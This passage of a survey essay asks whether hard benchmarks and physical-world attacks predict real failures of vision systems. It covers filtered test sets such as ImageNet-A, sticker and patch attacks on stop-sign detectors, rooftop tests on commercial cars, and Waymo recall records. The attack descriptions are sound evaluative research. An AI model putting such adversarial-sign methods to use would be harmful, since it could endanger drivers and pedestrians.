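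The same thing happened with language models. *SWAG* (2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each question gives a video caption and four possible next events, only one of which actually came next. Adversarial filtering removed clues that a committee of existing models could easily detect. *HellaSwag* (2019) explains that this filtering runs in rounds, each with a new random split into training and test questions, so that the final dataset is hard however it is split. People then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic.

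When SWAG came out, the best model got 59 percent right and a human expert got 85 percent. Two months later BERT, a new kind of language model, got 86 percent. Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models that existed at the time. In response, *HellaSwag* used adversarial filtering again to build a harder successor.

### From 2 percent to 90

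ImageNet-A stayed hard for models longer than SWAG did, but strong models now get most of it right. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for other systems to use. The best, PE-Core-L, got 90.2 percent of ImageNet-A right. *TuringViT* (2026) reports 89.7 percent for its own larger model. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that the graduate students who helped build the set would get about 90 percent. The encoders in *IronViT*'s comparison have fewer than half a billion parameters, so larger models may well score higher.

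PE-Core-L scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, where it scores 83.6 percent, but this doesn't mean the hard photographs have become easier than the ordinary ones, because the two tests use different sets of classes. ImageNet-A has 200 classes, chosen to be hard to confuse, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many similar breeds of dog. Some of the ImageNet-A photographs may also be in the large web collections that developers now train on, since they came from public sites.

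Even so, a forecast made in 2019 from scores of around 2 percent would have been badly wrong about later models. The errors mostly disappeared, although the photographs were the same and still resembled what people photograph. A filtered set is evidence about models similar to the one used to filter it, so a developer who replaces the model every year has to ask whether the new one is still similar enough.

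### Is the object too small in the frame?

If we knew what made these images hard, we could more easily predict which photographs a model will get wrong in use. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to misleading backgrounds, colours and textures. Taesiri and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the classifier could recognise the object if it were framed better.

Researchers resized each picture to 36 scales and cut out nine square crops at each scale, one centred on each cell of a three-by-three grid. They counted a picture as solvable if the classifier labelled at least one of these 324 views correctly. By that standard, ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A rose from 0.21 percent to 66.7 percent.

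That number is much less impressive than it sounds, because 324 independent random guesses among 200 possible answers would include the right one about 80 percent of the time. Taesiri and colleagues put their random baseline at 100 percent because they divide the number of attempts by the number of classes. A network's answers to overlapping crops aren't independent guesses, so the comparison with random guessing isn't quite fair to ResNet-50. But the result alone can't show that two thirds of the errors were problems of framing.

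A test with only one view of each picture is more convincing. Enlarging every picture and keeping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09 to 14.6 percent, and a small vision transformer's from about 10 to 24.7 percent. This fixed rule, which doesn't use the object's location, corrected about one in seven of ResNet-50's errors. It works because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the middle. Accuracy was up to 25 points higher on crops from the centre than on crops from elsewhere, compared with differences of about 1 to 5 points on most of the other test sets.

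The ten crops that Hendrycks and colleagues used in their filter wouldn't have revealed this. Ten-crop testing normally takes five patches of a picture and their mirror images, all at the same scale, so a tiny snail stays tiny in every crop.

*TuringViT* offers some support for the framing explanation. Its training recipe was built up one step at a time, and letting the model train on pictures of varied sizes and shapes raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 17.8 points, from 57.2 to 75.0 percent. The same change raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 12.5 points and on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions, by 8.6. However, larger pictures also contain more detail, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better framing from that of added detail.

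Taesiri and colleagues warn that progress on ImageNet-A, which was meant to measure recognition of unusual objects, may partly reflect models learning to zoom in on the centre of the image. An app that mislabels a distant snail is wrong whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting how often such errors will occur. If framing caused the error, an app that asks its users to fill the frame should make far fewer such errors than one that sorts pictures from a fixed garden camera, even if both run the same network. An ImageNet-A score does not show this difference.

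### Filtering again, with a stronger model

Taesiri and colleagues then made a new test set, ImageNet-Hard, from pictures that zooming didn't help a model classify. They took pictures from several existing test sets, including ImageNet-A and sets of sketches, artistic renditions and pictures with artificial damage such as fog. They ran a version of CLIP on all 324 views of each picture and kept the pictures it got wrong in every view.

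As in the search for object detectors' errors, some of the apparent failures were mistakes in the labels. One researcher flagged 3,133 of the 13,630 remaining pictures as doubtful. After 41 students reviewed them, the team removed 2,280. The finished set has 10,980 pictures, and the researchers estimate that about 15 percent of its labels are still wrong.

The scores show the same distortion as ImageNet-A, but with CLIP at the bottom instead of ResNet-50:

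| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

CLIP beats ResNet-50 by 71 points on ImageNet-A and loses to it by 13 on ImageNet-Hard. The sketches and renditions in ImageNet-Hard don't explain the reversal, because CLIP did far better than ResNet-50 on the full sets they came from. The reversal comes from the choice of filtering model, so neither gap reliably predicts how the two models would compare on a user's pictures. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored only 2.0 percent on ImageNet-Hard, hardly better than the original, which suggests that close relatives of the filtering model share its disadvantage.

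### Do natural tests agree with one another?

Filtering causes part of the problem, but even among unfiltered test sets, the ranking of models and the gaps between them vary from one set to another. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 networks, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy between 57 and 83 percent, for each of six practical tasks, tuning the training carefully each time. They then checked whether the networks that were better on ImageNet were also better at the new task.

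The table gives the slope of the line through the results for networks that score above 70 percent on ImageNet. A slope of 0.1 means that a network scoring ten points higher on ImageNet tends to score one point higher on the task.

| Task | Slope |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.02 |
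| Grading eye disease from retinal images | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, a better ImageNet network brought almost no improvement. Most of the networks already scored above 99 percent on the satellite images, so there was little left to gain. The eye disease task had more room for improvement, since the winners of a public competition on the same data reached 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. With extra data and other changes to the training, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

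A task's resemblance to ImageNet did not reliably predict how much it would benefit from networks that did better on ImageNet. Classifying microscope slides of proteins benefited most, though ImageNet contains no such images, while classifying photographs of leaves hardly benefited. Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images matters more. Earlier work had found strong agreement between results on ImageNet and on twelve other test sets, all of which, like ImageNet, came from the web.

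This doesn't contradict the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their models did the same task on both test sets, without further training, whereas Fang and colleagues retrained every network for a new task with new classes. Many companies retrain networks this way, and for them an ImageNet score, on ordinary or hard photographs, may be nearly useless for choosing between modern networks. On four of the six application tasks, a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

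Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, looked at household objects around the world. They tested 98 models on two collections, DollarStreet and GeoDE, for which people in many countries photographed things in their own homes. Each point gained on ImageNet went with 0.53 points on DollarStreet, compared with an average of 1.44 on three of the usual tests of robustness: sketches, artistic renditions and ObjectNet. Someone who judged progress by the usual tests would therefore expect more than twice the improvement that DollarStreet shows. (The average leaves out ImageNet-A, where the slope above the knee is far steeper still.)

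However, ImageNet accuracy explained 93 percent of the variation between models on DollarStreet, more than on any of those three tests. So it was a good guide to which models would do better on people's household objects, but not to how much better. It also didn't reflect how unevenly the gains were spread across regions. Accuracy on DollarStreet pictures from Europe rose almost twice as fast as on those from Africa, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17 points between regions. GeoDE had smaller gaps and no such trend.

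Richards and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of one vision transformer on DollarStreet pictures. Its accuracy on new DollarStreet pictures rose from 23 to 77 percent, and its gap between regions shrank from 17 to about 5 points, so its original errors were a poor measure of what it could do after this small change. Some of the gain must come from learning how DollarStreet names its categories. But the network also improved by 11.5 points on GeoDE, which it hadn't trained on, so its earlier layers seem to have already detected many of these objects' features.

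### Equal scores, different errors

Models with the same design, training data and test score can perform differently on other tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The copies all classified about 75.9 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was at most weakly related to its accuracy on damaged ones, and accuracy on one kind of damage didn't reliably go with accuracy on another.

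The copies differed much less on ObjectNet, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points. This was still more than chance would explain, so some copies were better than others at these photographs, but a developer would gain little by picking the best one. The copies also differed in which pictures they got wrong. Two of them gave different labels to 51 percent of ObjectNet's photographs, compared with 25 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. An error found in one copy may therefore be absent from another, even if only the training seed differs.

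D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among ten versions of a network meant to detect eye disease in clinics. The versions again differed only in random elements of training. They performed much alike on images from familiar types of camera, but their performance differed more on images from a new type. A few hundred labelled images from the new camera would be more useful to a hospital about to buy it than any general collection of hard photographs.

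Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether training on hard examples helps a model. They randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions or adversarial ones, meant to fool a model that answered as they wrote. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources. This study concerns training data, so it doesn't show that adversarial questions make a bad test. It does suggest that they have something in common that other questions lack, and that success on them doesn't necessarily carry over to other questions.

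### What hard photographs can still do

One argument for using hard natural images is that the errors they cause aren't peculiar to one network. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered images with ResNet-50 alone, yet every family of models they tried lost a lot of accuracy on the images that remained, including vision transformers, which work quite differently. They contrast this with earlier research on pixel-level perturbations, most of which fooled only models from the same family as the one they were computed for. Filtered language questions don't always transfer well either, as the questions BERT got wrong didn't reliably fool an older, weaker model.

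This is good evidence that models of that period shared weaknesses. It also qualifies the finding that copies of a network disagree, because a newly trained ResNet-50 still failed on nearly all of these photographs. The strict filter is probably part of the reason. Errors that pass a strict filter are more likely to recur in a similar model than errors taken from a list of everything one network got wrong.

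Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that ImageNet-A exposes methods that only seem to improve robustness. Training on pictures with repainted textures had greatly helped networks cope with artificial corruptions, but it added only 0.13 percentage points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training lowered the score from 2.17 to 1.68 percent. The best method they tried, which pastes parts of training images into one another, reached 7.3 percent. But they ran all of these experiments on ResNet-50, and the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. At around ResNet-50's level of accuracy, a method could make a network noticeably better on other photographs and hardly change its ImageNet-A score.

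The reply is stronger for models well above the knee, where a filtered set magnifies small differences. *TuringViT* compares five recent encoders whose ordinary accuracy spans only two points:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuringViT-24L | 83.9% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 73.6% |
| Seed1.5-ViT | 83.6% | 85.5% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| TuringViT-18L | 83.1% | 87.9% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
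| SigLIP2-L | 83.1% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| MobileCLIP2-L | 81.9% | 69.0% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

MobileCLIP2-L is clearly the weakest of the five models on ImageNet-A, and it is also the weakest on the other tests. It came last on ordinary accuracy too, but by so little that a developer might have ignored the difference. The tests rank the other four models differently. For example, TuringViT-18L and SigLIP2-L have the same ordinary accuracy, but TuringViT-18L is 3.6 points better on ImageNet-A and 4.7 points worse on ObjectNet. A developer who used ImageNet-A to choose between them would therefore get the worse model for objects in odd positions.

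Similar caution applies to the systems that now use these encoders. Huang and colleagues connected each encoder to the same language model, trained all the combinations in the same way and tested them on 22 sets of questions about pictures. Of the five encoders with an ImageNet-A score, PE-Core-L had the highest, but its average on the questions was the lowest, at 64.3 compared with 66.4 for the best. The gap is small, and many of the questions involve reading documents or charts, which ImageNet-A doesn't cover. PE-Core-L also came last of the five on the questions that depend most on seeing, though largely because of one counting test.

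## Do physical-world attacks work on the systems people use?

In the tests described so far, researchers gave image files directly to a model. A car takes pictures while it moves, and other software acts on the model's output. Researchers who study *physical-world attacks* come closer to these conditions by altering a real object, such as a road sign, and filming it. The result is natural in a different way from the envelope with the pasted cat, because the sign, the pattern and the street are all in front of the camera together, although the pattern usually comes from an optimiser. These experiments can test part of the recurrence claim, which is whether an error found on a computer also occurs in a working product.

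### What changes when the target is an object

Someone who edits an image file controls every pixel the model receives, but an attacker who alters a real sign has less control, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, and so does the light. The attacker can't alter the background. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not record a change as faint as the noise added to the panda. A pattern on a sign therefore has to be visible, and Eykholt and colleagues made theirs resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs.

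A car also films the same sign many times as it approaches. One wrong label may have no effect if the software takes a vote over several frames or tracks objects across them. An attack's "success rate" can therefore mean the share of frames in which the model is wrong, the share of approaches on which the system misses the sign, or the share on which the car fails to stop.

### The dispute over stop signs

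In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance would defeat most of these attacks. They printed small stop signs with computed perturbations and photographed them from two distances. With one kind of perturbation, the object detector YOLO detected the altered signs 45 percent as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, and 96 percent as often at 1.5 metres.

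The evidence from 1.5 metres was weak, because YOLO found only 28 percent of the unaltered signs at that distance. Another perturbation, computed against a classifier, worked better from further away. Nobody had designed any of these patterns to work at more than one distance.

Eykholt and colleagues looked for a pattern that fooled their classifier on average across many photographs of a sign. They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away. The classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" every time. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier made the same error in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames. It correctly labelled every sampled frame of an unaltered sign.

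However, the Eykholt team had cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled most of the image. A car has to find the sign first, which is a detector's job. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that a detector's imprecise boxes may disrupt the pattern by shifting and rescaling it, and that a detector also processes the sign's surroundings. They wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could make a physical object that fooled a detector.

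Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of the same four researchers, described three stop-sign patterns that reliably fooled detectors when inserted digitally into videos. When printed as signs, two worked only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, worked better, but possibly because the sign didn't stand out well against a tree. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to detectors, using it to hide real stop signs and to make detectors report signs that weren't there.

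The sceptics were right that the original stickers wouldn't work on a different kind of system. Their wider doubt lasted only a few months, because attackers could change the pattern once they knew why it had failed. Natural causes of error, such as snow on a sign, don't adapt when they fail to fool a detector.

### How much depends on the scene

Small changes in the scene can determine whether a physical attack works, even in a laboratory. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) showed this in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* with a green vase, a fixed camera and the object detector YOLOv2. They attached two-inch paper patches to a clear screen between the camera and the vase. Three patches had computed patterns meant to hide the vase from the detector, and a fourth was plain white. They recorded 500 frames in each of 20 conditions, which varied the vase's distance from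 the screen, the patch's position and the light bulb.

A researcher who tested the best computed patch in only one arrangement could have called it nearly perfect or useless. With the vase one inch behind the screen and the patch in the centre, YOLOv2 detected the vase 7 times under a halogen bulb and 419 times under an LED. With the vase ten inches behind the screen under the LED, it detected the vase 27 times with the patch in the centre and 500 times with the patch slightly to the right.

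The detector also made errors without any patch. At one inch under the LED, it missed the uncovered vase in every frame, so any patch would have appeared to work perfectly there. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore propose a score that subtracts these errors:

$$S(P)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{f_{\varnothing,e}-f_{P,e}}{n}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of conditions, $n$ is the number of frames in each, $f_{\varnothing,e}$ is the number of detections without a patch in condition $e$, and $f_{P,e}$ is the number with patch $P$. A score of 1 means the detector always found the vase without the patch and never with it. A negative score means the patch helped the detector.

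The three computed patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135, and the white square scored 0.241. One computed patch was therefore less effective than the white square, and covering part of the vase could account for nearly half of the best patch's score. Without the white square for comparison, researchers would attribute that whole score to the pattern.

The score weights all 20 conditions equally, so it doesn't predict results in any real room. An estimate for a house with only LED bulbs would average just the LED conditions, in which the patches did worse.

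### From missed frames to missed stops

When a detector misses a sign, the rest of the car's software may still prevent a driving error. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed stop signs with patterns from three earlier attack methods, filmed them in nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres away, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each band. In a driving simulator, they then deleted stop sign detections at random, at the miss rates they had measured. The simulated car otherwise ran normal software for tracking objects, planning and braking.

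The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5 to 71 percent of frames. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, none of them made the car cross the stop line in conditions where it stopped reliably for a clean sign.

The main reason was the distance at which the attacks worked. The software keeps tracking a sign for a number of frames after the last detection, so an attack has to keep working until the car is too close to stop. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance was about 15 metres. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but the detector still found it in 90 percent of frames between 20 and 15 metres, which was enough for the car to stop.

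The 71 percent figure is also less impressive when compared with the result for a clean sign, as Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recommend. It averages all nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLO v2, never found either sign. Averaged over the four nearer bands, it missed the altered sign in about 35 percent of frames and the clean one in about 24 percent, so the pattern raised the miss rate there by only about 11 percentage points.

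Detector attacks can still be dangerous despite the rest of the car's software. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking, and violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. One redesigned attack hid the stop sign in 62 percent of frames, compared with 71 percent for the earlier attack, but the car ran the sign every time at 35 miles per hour. The share of frames in which the sign is hidden is therefore a poor guide even to which attack is more dangerous.

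Whether the original attacks were harmless also depended on the car's settings. With other tracking and braking settings at 35 miles per hour, one original attack caused violations in 18 percent of runs on average, though in none at the harder of two braking levels. When the researchers used an earlier attack, printed on a T-shirt, to hide a pedestrian instead of a sign, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs.

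The simulation may understate the danger because it deleted detections independently of one another. If real misses come in long runs, for example while the sun is at a certain angle, the tracking software could lose a sign more easily than it did in the simulation.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Physical-world attacks have fooled some commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that adversarial signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. These results show that products can fail this way, but a successful attack on one system gives little idea of how many others share the weakness.

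*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks meant to hide signs from detectors. The tests used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both, which gave five functions to test. The cars' own software was secret, so the researchers computed each attack against two publicly available detectors. This made 30 combinations of function, attack and detector.

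Each car passed the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised the clean signs every time. The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two. Both successful combinations targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs, and no attack affected that car's recognition of speed limits.

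The next table compares these results with earlier measurements of the same attacks. The second column gives the success rates the attacks' inventors reported on detectors other than the one they attacked directly. The third and fourth columns come from Wang and colleagues' tests of printed stop signs on six research detectors.

| Attack | Reported by its inventors | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated success over a whole approach | Successful combinations in the cars |
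|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published record never worked on these cars, although its inventors had used it successfully on an unnamed commercial vehicle. There were too few successes on the cars to rank the three attacks reliably, but the results don't support the ranking in the published figures. Errors in rebuilding the attacks probably don't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three without the original code, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better against the detectors the attacks were designed for.

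The overall success rate of 2 in 30, or 6.7 percent, is specific to this mix of attacks and cars. An attacker who can put up several different signs needs only one that works, and one of the four cars was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands based on tests of one model from each of four of those brands.

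### What the cars remembered

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory of detected signs helped defeat the attacks. To test this, they placed a stop sign or speed limit sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position and kept them until they passed that spot, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

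With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed during the whole approach, since one brief detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that an approach consists of $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and that the attack works in each period with probability $f$. In the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' model, the chances of success are

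$$\text{hiding}=f^{\,m},\qquad \text{false sign}=1-(1-f)^m.$$

If $f$ is one half and $m$ is 5, a hiding attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time and a false sign about 97 percent. Both attacks would get the same score in a test that scores each frame separately.

The model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB presents a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. On the detector they were designed for, the hiding attack worked in about three times as large a share of frames as the false-sign attack. Over a whole approach, however, Wang and colleagues estimate that the hiding attack would succeed 45 percent of the time and the false-sign attack 88 percent.

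Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success in one period doesn't make success in the next more likely. But a pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to fool it at 19, so the true figure for hiding attacks may be higher. The car results are consistent with this, since every combination either worked all three times or never.

Memory also can't fully explain the failed attacks. The one car without this memory resisted all six altered stop signs, while the car that the attacks fooled had it. The cars may use detectors that differ from the public ones in ways that affect whether these patterns work. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor and leave the other causes to later work.

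The same memory affects natural errors. Glare that hides a sign for a second does no harm if the car sees the sign clearly before or after. But a car that detects a false sign for one second may keep the error until it has driven past. Gilmer and colleagues mention a natural source of false signs, pedestrians who wear shirts with road signs printed on them. To predict trouble on the road from a list of photographs that a detector gets wrong, researchers would first need to separate missed signs from false ones.

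### Shadows, wear and dirt

All the attacks in the rooftop tests used patterns that look artificial. Other attacks imitate things that appear on signs anyway, such as shadows, reflections and rust. These attacks seem closer to ordinary failures, but the evidence for this is mostly about how they look.

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) used about 4,500 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs to train an image generator to add realistic cracks, fading and dirt to a clean sign. A search then varied the damage until a classifier misread the sign. One classifier got 96.5 percent of clean signs right but only 4.6 percent of signs with this damage. The error persisted when the researchers printed a damaged speed-limit sign and photographed it indoors and outdoors, but they didn't test a commercial system.

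In a test of whether the damage looked natural, 32 people rated images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17, the generated damage 3.66, laser-beam attacks 2.17, and shadow attacks 1.66. The differences were statistically significant overall, but the significance test compared all four groups at once, so the low ratings for lasers and shadows could account for the result. The test doesn't establish that people find the generated damage as realistic as real signs, and the averages suggest they find it slightly less realistic.

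The ratings also don't measure how often such damage occurs. Real shadows fall on signs every sunny day, yet the shadow attacks got the lowest rating. A pattern of rust can look ordinary even if no sign will ever have it. Irshad and colleagues compare the attacks by "occurrence rate" and give wear the highest of three grades, reasoning that damaged signs are far more common than signs lit by lasers. That is surely true of damage in general, but their search could try up to 450 variations of the damage on a single sign and stopped when one caused an error. Its results are therefore not typical of damaged signs, just as ImageNet-A is not typical of photographs.

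They also tested photographs of signs with real damage, which are a better guide to ordinary failures. A classifier with no special training got 90.1 percent of them right, so it failed on about one in ten. The classifier described above failed on about 19 in 20 signs with optimised damage. The one-in-ten rate applies to damaged signs on the road only if the photographs are a representative sample of those signs.

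The generated damage was still useful for training. Adding it to half of the training pictures raised accuracy on signs with real damage to 95.4 percent, about halving the classifier's errors. Training on common corruptions such as blur raised accuracy to 93.4 percent. The generated damage seems to share something with real damage that ordinary corruptions lack, although the corruptions alone provided more than half of the gain.

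Some real signs cause errors even though nobody designed their markings to fool a detector. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another study of attacks on Faster RCNN, includes photographs of real stop signs with graffiti or stickers, in other languages, or partly hidden by the weather. People would recognise all of them, but the detector apparently did not. Because the researchers picked these photographs, they don't show how often the detector fails on real signs.

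### Natural and computed causes in the same car

To find out whether natural-looking findings predict failures in products better than computed ones do, researchers would have to test both on the same product. The closest case that Wang and colleagues list is a 2024 study of "natural attack capability" by Sato and colleagues. It tested whether pictures from text-to-image generators could make one Tesla model report a sign that wasn't there. Because the pictures were generated, the study didn't test signs that weather or vandals had altered.

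The rooftop experiment could have included a naturally weathered stop sign and one partly covered with blank white paper. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, so these two would have added about 20 minutes. If the weathered sign had gone undetected only in the car that also missed the signs with computed patterns, that would have been some evidence that computed attacks can identify the systems that ordinary damage will also defeat. If blank paper had worked as well as the stickers, the manufacturer would have learned little more from the computed pattern than from a piece of paper.

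## What do records of real failures show?

Experiments on roads and rooftops show how a car can fail, but not which failures happen in ordinary traffic. To learn that, researchers need records of real incidents, which journalists, manufacturers and government agencies compile for their own purposes. If naturalistic findings predict deployment failures, some of these incidents should match findings that researchers had already published. Several recent records are detailed enough to check, although they are much more useful for explaining single failures than for counting them.

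### What each kind of record leaves out

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Its editors collect news coverage and group reports of the same event into one entry. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of the incidents they cover reach the database. Our World in Data uses the database for the yearly counts in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, and warns that these counts are probably too low.

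*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that the editors added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. Three groups, on scams, political influence and sexual images, contain 64 entries. In most of these 64, the software produced what its user wanted, so they record harms but not model errors. The batch also contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched older local news there for manipulated election videos.

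The number of entries doesn't show how many errors occurred either. One entry concerns a report that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, while another concerns a single delivery robot that hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago. The causes are often unclear too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 review of more than 750 entries, concluded that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable.

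Crash reports for automated vehicles are more systematic. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires certain manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes that happen within 30 seconds of an automated system being in use. IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded road-safety institute, calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. One release of the data covers June 2025 to May 2026.

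NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the gaps in these data. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send back detailed data will learn of more crashes, and report more, than one that relies on customers to call. Companies can also ask the agency to keep their description of a crash confidential, even though researchers would need it to look for the cause.

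Even a manufacturer with good data misses many crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys. In 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the US.

Official investigations and recall reports contain much more about causes, but they cover few failures, and manufacturers write the recall reports. Investigators and manufacturers also have little reason to cite academic tests, so a missing citation doesn't prove that no such test existed.

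### Robotaxis that detected the hazard

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. An AI Incident Database entry for the same date describes a Waymo car in San Antonio that drove onto a flooded road and ended up in a waterway.

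The car detected the floodwater correctly but failed in what it did next, so a test of whether the software could recognise floodwater in photographs would have counted this as a success. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, though its chronology lists only this event. As a temporary remedy, the company kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This changed the conditions in which the cars were used, but not how they responded to floodwater.

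In a series of incidents with school buses, Waymo's cars also made their error after first responding to the hazard. In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus shows its stop signals. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and set off again.

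Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, none involving a collision. The feature was older, but the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so even a naturalistic test of the previous version, using real school buses, would have missed it.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents had happened after the company said the update was complete.

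At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

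Whether the failure recurred therefore depends on how one describes it. After the update, Waymo cars still passed stopped school buses, but perhaps no longer because they calculated that they were blocking the bus. A researcher who had predicted only that a Waymo car would pass a stopped school bus could claim success in January, even though a person had given the car the wrong answer.

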